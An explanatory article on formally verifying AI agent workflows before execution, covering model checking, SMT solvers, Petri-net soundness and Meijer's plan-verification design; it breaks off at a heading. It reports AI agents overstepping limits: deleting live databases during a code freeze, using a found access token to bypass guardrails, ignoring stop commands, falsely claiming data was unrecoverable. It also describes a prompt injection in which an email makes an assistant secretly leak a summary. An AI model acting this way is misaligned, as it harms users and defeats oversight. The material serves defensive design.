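# Formal verification of workflows before automated execution: whether precise process specifications make AI-driven operations safer

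## What does it mean to verify a workflow before it runs?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that every behaviour of a precisely described system satisfies a precisely stated rule. The idea goes back to the 1960s, and engineers have since used it on circuit designs, communication protocols and device drivers. One can also precisely describe a workflow, which is a defined set of steps with the permitted orders, branches and loops between them. Loan approvals, hospital discharges and server replacements run as workflows. People and conventional software used to carry them out, but now an AI agent may do so. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Some of those actions, such as sending money, are hard to reverse, which is the main reason to look for mistakes in a workflow before it runs.

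Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, calls a fraud-check service that rates the request clean or suspicious, and asks a manager to approve or refuse the refund. The fraud check and the manager's decision can happen in either order. If the check is clean and the manager has approved, the agent calls the payment service; otherwise the shop turns the customer down. The shop wants to be sure that it never pays a refund without both the clean check and the approval.

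### Specification, model and system

Verifying a workflow involves a specification, a model and a system, which are easily confused. The specification states precisely what the workflow must do or must never do, for instance "no payment before a clean fraud check and a manager's approval". The model is a simplified mathematical description of the workflow, perhaps a diagram of boxes and arrows (a workflow net is one well-studied kind). The system is what actually runs, including the agent and its instructions, the payment service, the database and the manager who approves payments.

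A check compares the specification with the model. If it succeeds, it proves only that no behaviour of the model breaks the specification.

Verification does not prove that the specification is the right one. Suppose the manager approves a refund of €40 and the agent pays €400. The rule above still holds, because an approval came before the payment, but the shop forgot to include the amount in it. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with one of the best-known correctness proofs in computing, warn that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes false assurance in cases where a formula is well formed but does not express the requirement behind it.

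Checking a model doesn't by itself prove anything about the system. Lecture slides in RWTH Aachen's *Quest for correctness* describe this kind of verification as "only as good as the model of the system". If the payment service times out, retries and sends the money twice, but the model treats payment as a single step that happens once, the proof is correct for the model and the shop still loses money. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) present *Agentproof*, a tool that automatically extracts workflow diagrams from agent software. They say a faithful diagram must include every step in the software, add none, and join two steps with an arrow exactly when the software permits that transition. They still have to trust their extraction program and the software underneath it.

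With more work, a proof can get much closer to what the machine runs. The kernel report *seL4* describes a machine-checked proof that extends from an abstract specification down to the program code, but assumes that the compiler, hardware and boot code are correct. For some processor types, the proof now extends to the binary code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that faults can still occur where the proof relies on assumptions. It presents this as an advantage, because a short list of assumptions is easier to inspect than thousands of lines of code. That seems right, provided someone inspects the list.

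A workflow can be checked even if it includes a language model whose choices nobody can predict. The mathematical model can treat the agent as a step that may take any of the permitted branches, so the check covers every choice. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977), a founding paper on programs that run side by side, already allowed a step to have several possible outcomes. The result applies to the agent only if the surrounding software actually stops it from leaving the diagram. The check also covers only the order of steps, so it can establish that a fraud assessment comes before the payment, but not that a language model making the assessment gets it right. Xavier and colleagues exclude the truth of language-model outputs from what their tool tries to prove.

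### From testing some runs to checking all of them

Developers ordinarily find mistakes by testing. The shop's developers invent some requests, run them and see whether the right thing happens. Testing has the great advantage of exercising the real system, but it covers only the runs that somebody tried. Verification, as the software consultancy Thoughtworks explains it, covers all possible behaviours within a defined model. The difference grows quickly once several things happen at the same time. Suppose ten refunds are under way, each with a check, an approval and a payment still to come, in that order. The thirty steps can interleave in about 4 × 10²⁴ ways. According to Lamport, this explosion of possible orders makes it impossible to test such programs exhaustively, and the untested orders leave "occasional mysterious program failures" behind.

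Model checking avoids this difficulty by having a computer visit states instead of orders of events. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, who won the Turing Award for inventing the method, list its three components in their award lecture, *Model Checking* (2009): a language for specifications, a way to encode the system as a set of states with steps between them, and a procedure that searches those states exhaustively. The specification language is usually a temporal logic, a notation for rules about order in time. In a model of a single refund, the fraud check is open, clean or suspicious; the approval is open, granted or refused; and the money is paid or unpaid. That makes 18 combinations, and the shop's rule forbids eight of them: every paid state except the one with a clean check and a granted approval. The model checker starts with the check and approval open and the money unpaid, follows every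 permitted step, and reaches ten states, none of them forbidden. The rule therefore holds for this model whatever the agent, the fraud service and the manager do.

Now suppose a developer adds a shortcut that pays refunds under €20 as soon as the fraud check comes back clean. The search then reaches a forbidden state, and the model checker returns the path that led there. A customer asks for €15, the check comes back clean, and the shop pays while the manager's approval is still open. Such a path is called a counterexample, a concrete sequence of steps that breaks the specification. Clarke and colleagues say that some people use model checking for its counterexamples alone, which makes sense because a developer can read one without knowing any logic. But a counterexample doesn't show whether the workflow or the specification is wrong. The shortcut may be a bug, or the rule may be too strict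 because the shop was happy to skip the manager for small sums.

Model checking is limited by the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of refunds checked together. The ten refunds above have about a million joint states (four positions each, so 4¹⁰), which Clarke and colleagues said plain enumeration can handle. Twenty refunds have about a trillion. Refunds that do not affect one another can be checked separately, but those that draw on a shared budget may have to be checked together. Researchers have spent decades trying to manage this "state explosion", mostly by leaving out details that do not matter to the rule being checked or by finding compact ways to represent huge sets of states.

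Theorem proving does not require enumerating every state. Someone writes a proof, and a program such as Lean checks it step by step. Lamport's paper shows the typical pattern with a buffer that has room for a fixed number of messages. To prove that a sender never overfills it and a receiver never reads from it when empty, he finds a statement that is true at the start and that no step of either program can make false, so it is always true. The same argument works for the refund. The statement "If the money is paid, the check was clean and the manager approved" is true at the start because nobody has paid anything. The check and the manager's answer can only fill in what was still undecided, and payment becomes possible only when both conditions hold, so no step can make the statement false. The proof is the same for one refund or a billion, and it works even if the set of states is infinite.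 However, theorem proving requires human labour. Katoen (2019), in *Model Checking*, lists "high user involvement" next to "hard guarantees", and Clarke and colleagues recall that proofs by hand did not scale to large programs. Researchers have begun to apply theorem proving to agents' workflows. *Lean4Agent* (2026) turns a workflow into a Lean definition with steps, arrows, an entry and exits, then applies structural and semantic checks to it.

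An SMT solver (short for "satisfiability modulo theories") has a narrower task, which is to determine whether any values satisfy a set of conditions all at once. Suppose the shop allows several partial refunds on one purchase, each no larger than the price, and wants the total never to exceed the price. To check this, one has the solver search for a price p and two refunds r₁ and r₂ that break the rule, with r₁ ≤ p, r₂ ≤ p and r₁ + r₂ > p. It might return a counterexample with a price of €100 and two refunds of €60. If no such values existed, the rule would hold for all amounts, including those that no tester would think of. According to *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, an introduction to the field, a solver typically replaces each inequality with a true-or-false placeholder, searches for a combination that satisfies the logic, and then uses a separate arithmetic procedure to check whether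 actual numbers fit. If they don't, it rules that combination out and tries another.

The same article gives an example of how much verification depends on the model. A search routine adds two positions in a list to find the midpoint. On a machine with 32-bit integers, 2³⁰ plus 2³⁰ comes out negative, so the routine looks outside the list. A solver that models the machine's arithmetic finds this fault, which a solver that reasons about ideal integers would miss.

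### Safety and liveness

The shop's rule about payment requires that something bad never happens. Lamport called such rules safety properties and distinguished them from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. A liveness property for the refund would be that every request eventually ends in a payment or a refusal. The shop needs both, because a workflow that never pays anyone still satisfies the safety property.

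Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, formalized the distinction between safety and liveness properties. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the workflow stops. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. The rule that money must not leave without approval is a safety property, because nothing that happens after an unapproved payment can undo the violation. A rule is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued into a run that satisfies the rule. The rule that a customer must eventually get an answer is a liveness property, because an answer could still come however long the customer has waited. Alpern and Schneider also proved that any rule about single runs is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

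A monitor that checks the workflow as it runs can detect a safety violation when it happens, and it can block a forbidden payment if it receives the request before the money is sent. It can never detect that a liveness property has failed, because the required event may still happen. A model checker can detect such a failure by finding a loop in which the request circulates forever. But it will also find the run in which the manager never answers, so proving the liveness property requires assuming that the manager eventually will. Lamport had to make a similar assumption to rule out runs in which one program takes every turn. Such an assumption is usually harmless for a computer's scheduler but risky for a manager who may be on holiday. The shop could instead require an answer within five working days, which turns the rule into a safety property because anyone can see on the sixth day that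 it has failed.

### Four moments at which to check

The earliest time to check a workflow is before deployment, when the shop can check its refund workflow once for all future requests. *Agentproof* does this, as does *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (2026), which describes agents and their coordination as reusable parts and checks for unsafe combinations at design time. The next opportunity is before an agent executes a plan, the sequence of actions it proposes for one task. If the shop lets its agent work out its own steps for an unusual complaint, software can examine those steps before the first action. During the run, a monitor can inspect each action as the agent requests it. Afterwards, an auditor can compare the logs with the workflow model, a process called conformance checking.

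Verifying a workflow before it runs can refer to checking the workflow itself or checking a plan, both of which Dantas and colleagues class as "pre-execution". A check of the workflow covers all its branches, while a check of a plan covers one sequence and must be repeated for the next customer. Checking a plan also requires the complete plan, which doesn't exist when an agent decides each step after seeing the result of the last one.

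An example from Xavier and colleagues shows the advantage of checking a workflow before it runs. An email agent sorts messages into urgent and normal, drafts a reply and sends it. A developer adds a drafting step for normal messages but forgets to connect it to the sending step, so normal messages stop after drafting without any error. A monitor would not detect the problem until a normal message arrived, whereas an analysis of the diagram finds the dead end at once and prints the path to it.

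Still, checks during and after a run can catch problems that earlier checks cannot. Some agent software can change its own workflow while it runs, for example by adding another agent, and the proof made before deployment then no longer applies to the workflow that is running. Only a monitor can check the actual amount, account number and text that the language model wrote. An audit can't prevent errors in the run it examines, but it can reveal that the fraud service has been returning a third answer, "unavailable", which the workflow model never included.

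In 15 of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues surveyed, the check happens before execution; in eight it happens during the run, and in six afterwards. In the other nine, the check has no defined time. Most of the 15 need a finite workflow that somebody has specified in advance. If an agent receives its task as a paragraph of English and improvises, there is very little to check before the run.

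## Why give an AI agent precise steps instead of written instructions?

Anyone who knows a job can easily write instructions for it in English, so a shop that could tell its agent "refund customers promptly, but check with a manager" needs a good reason to use a formal notation instead. Advocates of precise steps make four arguments of unequal strength: that prose is ambiguous, that some actions are irreversible, that tests cover only the runs that happen to occur, and that a small, trustworthy program can check the work of an untrusted agent.

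### The arguments for precise steps

In the shop's sentence, "check with a manager" could mean getting permission or just sending a note. A language model will choose one meaning, perhaps a different one for the next customer. To write a workflow, the shop has to decide which it means, because the payment step either waits for the approval or doesn't. But a careful author could remove the ambiguity in English too, by writing "do not pay until a manager has approved the exact amount". Written instructions also go out of date, though workflows can too. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon blamed one of its recent outages on an engineer who followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

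A more serious problem is that even clear English instructions don't guarantee that the agent will follow them. *Guardians of the Agents*, a 2025 article by Erik Meijer in *ACM Queue*, describes an email assistant that can fetch and send mail. A user named Michelle asks it to summarize her inbox. One of the emails, posing as a compliance notice, tells the assistant to send the summary to an outside address and not to mention it, and the assistant obeys. This attack, called prompt injection, works because language models can't reliably distinguish instructions they should follow from text they should only process. Better wording won't solve this, because the attacker can also write clear instructions.

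No one can recall the summary once it has reached the attacker, so finding the leak in a log the next day is little help. A monitor that inspects each outgoing message before it leaves would stop the leak. Meijer thinks monitoring during the run also comes too late, because by then the assistant has already fetched private mail, but this is less convincing because Michelle asked it to fetch her mail. The advantage of checking the whole plan is that the shop learns about a forbidden step before it has carried out half of the others.

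Some actions can also be made reversible. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The founder, quoted in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, said that a single command deleted the backups too. According to the account of Railway, which hosted the data, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, anyone who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion command sent by a program took effect at once. Railway recovered the data and extended the delay to commands from programs. That was probably less work than proving anything about the agent, but a delay like this cannot undo an email that has already arrived.

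Testing is also weaker when the system includes a language model, because the same request may produce different actions tomorrow. A test that passes today therefore guarantees little, even about the case it covered. 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия* describes a February 2026 incident involving Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta. An assistant called OpenClaw worked correctly on her test email account, but when she connected it to her real one, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and carried on when she told it to stop. A check of the rule "no deletion without confirmation" would not depend on which mailbox she had tried, but somebody would have had to think of the rule and enforce it.

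The strongest argument is that the shop doesn't have to trust the language model if the agent must supply a certificate that its plan is safe. *Automation and Validation* (2025) uses "certificate" to mean evidence that takes far less effort to check than the solution took to find. For example, a computer may take years to find the prime factors of a large number, but anyone can multiply them to check the answer. The checker will reject a bad certificate even if the model is careless or under an attacker's control. Unlike the argument from ambiguity, this one doesn't weaken as language models get better at understanding English. The shop does still have to trust the checker, the rules and the descriptions of the tools.

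### Meijer's proposal: proof before action

In Meijer's design, the agent must plan all its steps before any tool runs. When Michelle asks for her summary, the language model writes a small workflow as structured data. The first step fetches the emails and names the result `emails_fetched`, the second summarizes `emails_fetched` and names the result `email_summary`, and the third returns `email_summary` to her. When the model writes the plan, these names stand for values that don't exist yet. The malicious email can't add a step, because the plan is complete before the software fetches any mail. The summarizing step also uses a language model, so the email could still distort the summary, but the plan sends the summary only to Michelle.

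The plan itself may still be bad, because an attacker may have hidden instructions in a tool's description or the user may have asked for something forbidden. So a checker compares the plan with a policy before anything runs. Meijer's example policy names a source (the result of fetching email) and a sink (the body of an outgoing message), and forbids data to flow from the source to the sink if the recipient is outside the company. A program such as CodeQL, which traces how data moves through code, looks for a forbidden path. It finds none in Michelle's plan. In a malicious plan, the emails flow into the summary and the summary flows into a message to the attacker, so the checker rejects the plan.

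Other rules concern what a step does. For these, Meijer uses preconditions, which state what must be true before a step, and postconditions, which state what the step should make true. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the agent plans a single call that deletes `*.txt`, meaning every text file. The obvious postcondition is that neither `foo.txt` nor `bar.txt` exists afterwards. The plan satisfies this but also deletes every other text file. To prevent this, Meijer uses a frame condition, which states what must stay the same.

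Meijer's frame condition, as printed, applies to the deletion tool and requires that files not matching the given pattern survive. A tool given the pattern `*.txt` can satisfy this condition and still delete `notes.txt`. The task therefore needs its own condition, that every file other than `foo.txt` and `bar.txt` survives. The checker then rejects the plan to delete all text files, and it can use the tool's condition to prove that deleting the two files by name is safe.

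Meijer's introduction requires the agent to prove that its plan is safe, but in his worked examples the agent supplies only the plan, and outside tools analyse it. His later talks include both versions. In *I've never seen anything scarier than an LLM with tool calls* (Meijer, 2026), agents attach machine-checkable safety proofs to their plans. In *Return of the Theorem* (Meijer, 2026), SMT solvers check the plans against business rules written as Horn clauses (statements such as "if the check is clean and the manager has approved, payment is allowed"). Neither version requires anyone to trust the agent. But the promise of a simple checker fits the version with proofs better, because a program that only checks a finished proof can be small, whereas CodeQL and SMT solvers are large programs that may have bugs.

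Meijer compares his design with Java and .NET. These platforms translate programs into bytecode, an intermediate code, and verify it before running it. The verifier rejects code that could corrupt memory, treat one type of data as another or access data it isn't allowed to. This check doesn't depend on an honest programmer or a correct translation. Like bytecode, an agent's plan comes from an untrusted source and is written in a restricted notation, and a program can inspect it before it does any harm.

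The comparison with Java has limits. Java's designers wrote one set of rules for every program, but they could not have written the shop's rules about refunds. Java's verifier also does not check a program's purpose, so a program that deletes every customer record will pass if it handles memory properly. Finally, the Java platform both defines and executes its bytecode instructions, whereas an agent's tool acts on a payment service or a database that may not behave as the postcondition states.

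Even in Java, some checks have to happen while the program runs. Meijer gives the example of list bounds. The verifier can't establish that a program will stay within them, so the platform checks each access as it happens. He therefore combines verification with monitoring. But he goes too far when he claims that verifying plans eliminates the need for rollbacks, because a payment service can still fail between two steps of a safe plan.

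### Two accidents and the missing rules

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an AI agent from the programming platform Replit. After nine days the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and issued eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then said recovery was impossible, but Lemkin got the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable" and something that "should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025).

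Lemkin wrote an unambiguous rule, "no changes during a freeze", that would have stopped the agent if it had been enforced. But the rule was only text for the language model to read, and SaaStr says Replit's architecture made it impossible to enforce a true freeze.

Another rule, "an agent working on the development version never touches live data", would have been enough. Lemkin would probably not have written it, since SaaStr admits "we never thought" that the two versions shared a single database. If he had drawn a model of the system, he would presumably have drawn two databases, and the check would have passed. Replit's engineers were in a better position to write the rule, and separating development from live data is a familiar idea. According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to a development database while the published app uses another. This separation protects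 the live data without requiring any proof about the agent.

The accident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, is more disputed. According to The Standard, the *Financial Times* reported that in December 2025 engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also says the event affected one cost-reporting service in one region and prompted no customer inquiries.

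In both accounts, someone's access was too broad. AI Incident Database's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) reproduces a report from The Verge that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off on a change, but had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected. Requiring a second person's approval before anyone deletes a live environment would have prevented the accident, and people at Amazon had evidently already thought of that rule. A workflow model that included the approval step would have passed verification even though the real access settings let Kiro skip it. Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that the earlier requirement had exceptions.

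The two accidents are stronger evidence for enforceable rules than for proofs. Meijer's design would have helped if its checker had been the only way to reach the database or the environment. The PocketOS agent had another way. It found an access token stored on the user's machine and used it to send the deletion command directly.

### The case for flexibility

People use agents because requests don't follow a script. If the shop could lay down every step in advance, an ordinary program could handle refunds more cheaply. Meijer's design answers part of this objection by having the agent write a new plan for each request. But the agent has to complete the plan before it sees the data, which it can't do for an instruction such as "deal with whatever my urgent emails ask for". It could plan again after reading the emails, but then an attacker's text could influence the new plan, and only the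 policy check would be left to block a harmful one. Separating planning from data to keep injected instructions out therefore makes the agent less flexible. Meijer acknowledges that nobody has formally measured how planning in advance affects an agent's usefulness, though he expects it to improve the language model's reasoning.

Fixed steps also fail in situations nobody foresaw. If the fraud service returns "unavailable" and the workflow has no branch for that, the refund stops. An agent with more freedom might look up the customer's history and ask the manager what to do, but it might also do something much worse. SaaStr traces the deletion at Replit to database queries that came back empty, and Abdelwahab writes that the agent at PocketOS treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. The shop should probably accept the stoppage, because a late refund is better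 than a wrong one. A hospital might not be able to accept a stoppage, in which case its workflow would need a way to hand the case to a person.

Formal checks can also create false confidence. TechRadar's *I broke something* describes a developer who told a coding agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The folder of copies contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led back to the originals. When the agent cleaned up, it followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files. A formal rule that allowed deletions only inside the copy folder might well have accepted the cleanup, since the links were inside it. A developer who had seen the plan pass a formal check might also have been less careful about backups, though that is conjecture.

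The usual reply is to specify only the consequential steps precisely. The shop's agent can read messages, search old orders and draft replies in any order, but the payment service rejects any request without a clean fraud check and a manager's approval for that amount. Phoenix writes in *Formal Verification for Agent Orchestration* that one can prove properties of the routing, permissions and budgets in the ordinary software around the agent, but can only test the language model. Specifying fewer steps also reduces the work of formal proof, which *Automation and Validation* recommends only where errors are very expensive. A manager is also more likely to read a few approval requests than a hundred. Meijer warns that users who constantly face such requests end up clicking "Allow" without looking.

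It is hard to know which steps are consequential. Fetching mail and sending mail each look harmless, but together they leaked Michelle's inbox. Whether a database deletion at Railway could be undone depended on how the command arrived. The steps left to the agent can also corrupt the fixed ones, for instance if the agent misreads a complaint and the manager approves a refund based on its summary. Fixing only the consequential steps therefore works best for a business like the refund shop, where all the money leaves through one payment service that can refuse a request. A general office assistant can do damage through many combinations of its dozens of tools, so its owner would have to fix much more of what it does.

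## How is a workflow checked for dead ends and double execution?

A step that accidentally runs twice or a case that gets stuck halfway is usually a mistake whatever the workflow is for, so a program can look for both without a specification written for the particular business. Bruni writes in his university lecture slides, *Analysis of WF nets*, that one can detect such flaws "without any knowledge about the actual content of the Business Process". The standard method describes the workflow as a workflow net, a kind of Petri net, and tests whether the net is sound. Soundness means that the workflow can always finish, that no work is left pending when it does, and that every step can run in at least one case.

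### Petri nets and workflow nets

A Petri net consists of places, drawn as circles, and transitions, drawn as rectangles. Arrows run from places to transitions and from transitions to places. Each place can hold tokens. In a model of a workflow, a transition is a step and a place is a condition between steps, such as "the fraud check is still to do". A transition can fire when every place with an arrow into it holds at least one token. Firing removes one token from each of those places and adds one to each place that the transition's arrows lead to. The distribution of tokens over the places is called the marking, and it represents the workflow's state.

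These rules can express the usual routes through a workflow. A transition with two outgoing arrows starts two parallel branches, and a transition with two incoming arrows waits for both branches. If two transitions need the same token, only one can take it, so the place that holds it represents a choice between them.

A workflow net is a Petri net with one start place, which no arrow enters, and one end place, which no arrow leaves. Every other place and transition must lie on some path between them. A token in the start place represents one new case, such as one refund request.

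The shop's refund workflow has the same shape as the car-insurance claim example in van der Aalst's *Verification of Workflow Nets* (1997). A request puts a token in *start*. A fork replaces it with two tokens, one in *to check* and one in *to decide*. The fraud check moves the first token to *checked*, and the manager's decision moves the second to *decided*. A join takes both tokens and puts one in *ready*, from which either "pay" or "refuse" moves it to *end*. Since the check and the decision can finish in either order, the net has seven reachable markings: *start*, four combinations of the two branches, *ready* and *end*.

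Unlike the ten-state model in the first section, this net doesn't record whether the check was clean or what the manager said, so both "pay" and "refuse" are possible whatever the answers were. Van der Aalst replaces every decision that depends on data with a free choice, because people and other programs set the data.

### The three conditions

When he wrote, more than 250 systems for running workflows were available, and none of those he had evaluated could check for deadlocks. He proposed three conditions for a sound net. In these conditions, i is the marking whose only token is in the start place, and o is the marking whose only token is in the end place. M →* M′ means that some sequence of firings (possibly empty) leads from M to M′, and M ≥ o means that M has at least one token in the end place.

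1. From every marking the workflow can reach, it can still finish. In symbols, ∀M: (i →* M) ⇒ (M →* o).
2. When a token arrives in the end place, no other token is left anywhere. In symbols, ∀M: (i →* M and M ≥ o) ⇒ M = o.
3. Every step can happen in at least one run. In symbols, for every transition t there are markings M and M′ such that i →* M and t leads from M to M′.

The refund net meets all three conditions, which you can confirm by checking its seven markings. Xavier and colleagues describe the dead-end and exit checks in their tool for agent software as closely analogous to these conditions.

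The first condition requires only that the workflow *can* finish. If the manager may send a request back for more information, the request could loop forever, but the net is still sound as long as there is always a way out. To conclude that every request *will* finish, we have to assume that nobody takes the loop every time. Van der Aalst considers this assumption reasonable for office work. A loop with no way out, called a livelock, breaks the first condition.

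### A refund paid twice

Suppose a developer mistakenly uses a join that passes on each token as it arrives instead of waiting for both. In the net, two transitions replace the original join. One moves a token from *checked* to *ready*, and the other from *decided* to *ready*. A customer then asks for €500.

| What happens | Tokens afterwards | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| The request arrives | *start* | €0 |
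| Both branches begin | *to check*, *to decide* | €0 |
| The fraud check finishes | *checked*, *to decide* | €0 |
| The join passes on the first token | *ready*, *to decide* | €0 |
| The shop pays | *end*, *to decide* | €500 |
| The manager decides | *end*, *decided* | €500 |
| The join passes on the second token | *end*, *ready* | €500 |
| The shop pays again | *end*, *end* | €1,000 |

The net breaks the second condition at the first payment, when a token reaches *end* while the manager still has a decision to make. It also breaks the first condition, because there are always two tokens after the fork and the workflow can never reach the marking with a single token in *end*. Only the third condition holds, because every step can happen. A tester who stopped watching after the first payment might see nothing wrong.

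### A refund that never finishes

The opposite mistake is to start one branch and wait for two. Suppose the shop decides that small refunds need only the fraud check and large ones only the manager's decision. The developer replaces the fork with a choice but keeps the original join. The €500 request goes to the manager, whose decision puts a token in *decided*. The join also needs a token in *checked*, but no step can now put one there, so the request is stuck in what is called a deadlock.

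The net has five reachable markings, and none has a token in *end*, so it breaks the first condition. It also breaks the third, because the join, "pay" and "refuse" can never fire. The second condition holds only because no request ever finishes. No program crashes, so the shop may learn of the fault only when the customer complains.

Some deadlocks affect only certain requests. Suppose the developer keeps both branches and records the answers as tokens in separate places. "Pay" requires a clean check and an approval, while "refuse" requires a suspicious check and a refusal. If the check is clean but the manager refuses, neither step can fire. Tests of only the two obvious cases would miss this deadlock.

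### Linking the end back to the start

The direct way to check soundness is to build a graph of all reachable markings. As Bruni explains, every transition must appear somewhere in the graph, the final marking o must be reachable from every marking in it, and no other marking may have a token in the end place. But the graph can be infinite if a faulty loop keeps producing tokens.

Van der Aalst found an equivalent test. It adds one transition that moves a token from the end place back to the start place, so that the workflow can run repeatedly. The original net is sound exactly when this extended net, starting from i, is live and bounded. A net is live if every transition can eventually fire from every reachable marking. It is bounded if there is a limit to the number of tokens that any place can hold.

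Each of the shop's first two mistakes violates one of the test's two conditions. With the faulty join, one request puts two tokens in *end*. Both return to *start*, and their number doubles with each pass, so the extended net is unbounded. With the choice followed by the original join, the extended net never holds more than one token, but it gets stuck, so it is not live.

To prove this, suppose first that the extended net is live and bounded. Because it is live, the added transition can always eventually fire again, so a token can reach the end place from any marking. If other tokens remained, they would still be there when the next round began. Repeating the same firings would add more of them each round, and the net would be unbounded. So no other tokens remain, which establishes the first two conditions. Liveness also implies the third.

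Now suppose the original net is sound. If its tokens could accumulate without limit, some marking M would lead to a marking M + L, where L is the extra tokens. The firings that take M to o would then take M + L to o + L, which would violate the second condition. The original net is therefore bounded, and so is the extended net, because the added transition only restarts the original net from i. The extended net is also live, because from any marking the case can finish, restart and then reach any step.

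The theorem helps because researchers had already studied liveness and boundedness for decades. General Petri net tools can therefore check workflows, and some of the methods do so without listing the markings.

### The cost of checking

A workflow net describes one refund at a time and assumes that refunds do not affect one another, which avoids the million joint states of ten simultaneous refunds. But the markings still multiply with the number of parallel branches inside one workflow. *Instantaneous, Comprehensible, and Fixable Soundness Checking of Realistic BPMN Models* (Kräuter, Stünkel and colleagues, 2024) measured this with artificial workflows of n parallel branches, each m steps long. Such a workflow has (m + 1)ⁿ + 3 states, so the refund workflow, with two one-step branches, has seven. The paper's checker took 3 milliseconds for ten one-step branches, 790 milliseconds for 17,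 and 8.8 seconds for 20, which produce about a million states.

One remedy is to shrink the net before searching it. Van der Aalst gives rules that replace one step with two in a row, a choice between two, two in parallel, or a loop, and he shows that each rule and its reverse preserve soundness. He meant them for editing a workflow safely, but applying them in reverse also shrinks a net for checking. In the refund example, "pay" and "refuse" merge into one step, and the fork, its two branches and the join merge into another. Those two steps then merge into a single step, which is sound, so the original net was sound too. With the faulty join, the reduction stops early because no rule matches a fork whose branches don't wait for each other. This doesn't prove an error, because some sound nets can't be reduced to a single step either, so a checker still has to examine what is left.

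Another remedy is to restrict the kinds of choice a workflow may contain. In a free-choice net, two transitions that can use the same token must need exactly the same tokens, so the options at a choice don't depend on what has happened in another branch. An algorithm can decide soundness for these nets in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the net's size. According to van der Aalst, only COSA among the commercial systems he evaluated allowed workflows outside this class.

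The refund net is free-choice because "pay" and "refuse" both need only the token in *ready*. It might stop being free-choice if the shop recorded the answers as tokens. The developer could then repair the deadlock over mixed answers by adding a refusal step that requires a clean check and the manager's refusal. That step would compete with "pay" for the token that records the clean check, but each would also need a different second token. This hardly matters for such a small net, but it suggests that workflow models stay in the easy class partly because they leave out data.

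The difficulty of checking soundness in unrestricted nets remained open for about two decades, until Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt proved in *The complexity of soundness in workflow nets* (2022) that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete. In the worst cases, checking therefore needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the net. Earlier papers had suggested the same result, but they reasoned invalidly from the fact that liveness and boundedness are each that hard to check on their own. Checking both together can be easier than checking one. In free-choice nets, for example, checking boundedness alone is EXPSPACE-complete, but checking both takes only polynomial time.

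Blondin and colleagues also studied generalised soundness, which requires that any number of tokens placed in *start* together can all reach *end*. This matters if tokens from different requests can mix, because a net can be sound for one token and get stuck with two. Generalised soundness is stricter than soundness for one token, but it is easier to check, and the check needs only polynomial memory.

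Cancellation makes the problem much harder. If a customer withdraws a request, the shop may want to remove all of that request's tokens, wherever they are. Petri nets with "resets" can model this, but no algorithm can decide soundness for all such nets. *Soundness of reset workflow nets* (Blondin, Finkel and Hofman, 2025) proves that generalised soundness is also undecidable for them. The paper gives a procedure that always correctly reports either that the net can finish properly from one token or that it lacks generalised soundness. If both are true, the procedure reports only one.

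### Errors in industrial process models

Workflows drawn by companies are usually far from these worst cases. In *Instantaneous Soundness Checking of Industrial Business Process Models*, Fahland, Favre and colleagues (2009) compared three ways of checking 735 models from financial services, telecommunications and other fields: Woflan, a workflow checker that van der Aalst helped to develop; LoLA, a model checker for Petri nets; and a technique that divides a diagram into blocks with one entry and one exit each. They conclude that an industrial model can be checked in a few milliseconds, so a drawing program can do it while someone is still editing. Kräuter and colleagues report that only 3% of the models in that study had more than 1,000 states.

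Errors are still common enough to look for. In *Detection and Prediction of Errors in EPCs of the SAP Reference Model*, Mendling, Verbeek and colleagues (2007) examined 604 process diagrams that SAP supplied as a blueprint for installing its business software. They automatically translated the diagrams into YAWL, a workflow language with precise rules, and analysed them with a checker called WofYAWL. At least 34 diagrams (5.6%) contained errors, and complicated diagrams were more likely to contain them.

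One of the 34 describes how a company issues quality certificates, and it contains the shop's first mistake. Two branches start in parallel and meet at a join that doesn't wait for both. Mendling and colleagues point out that a checker can find this mismatch but cannot determine whether the fork or the join is wrong, because that depends on what the company wants.

The 5.6% is a lower bound because WofYAWL tests a weaker condition, relaxed soundness, which requires only that every step take part in at least one run that finishes properly. The refund workflow that gets stuck on a clean check and a manager's refusal would pass, since each of its steps appears in one of the two successful cases. Mendling and colleagues chose the weaker condition because people often draw such diagrams to show the expected course and leave out the exceptions. An incomplete diagram does little harm if an experienced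 clerk reads it, but it would be more dangerous if software followed it literally. The figure counts errors in diagrams, so it doesn't show how many companies ran a faulty process.

### Recent checkers for BPMN

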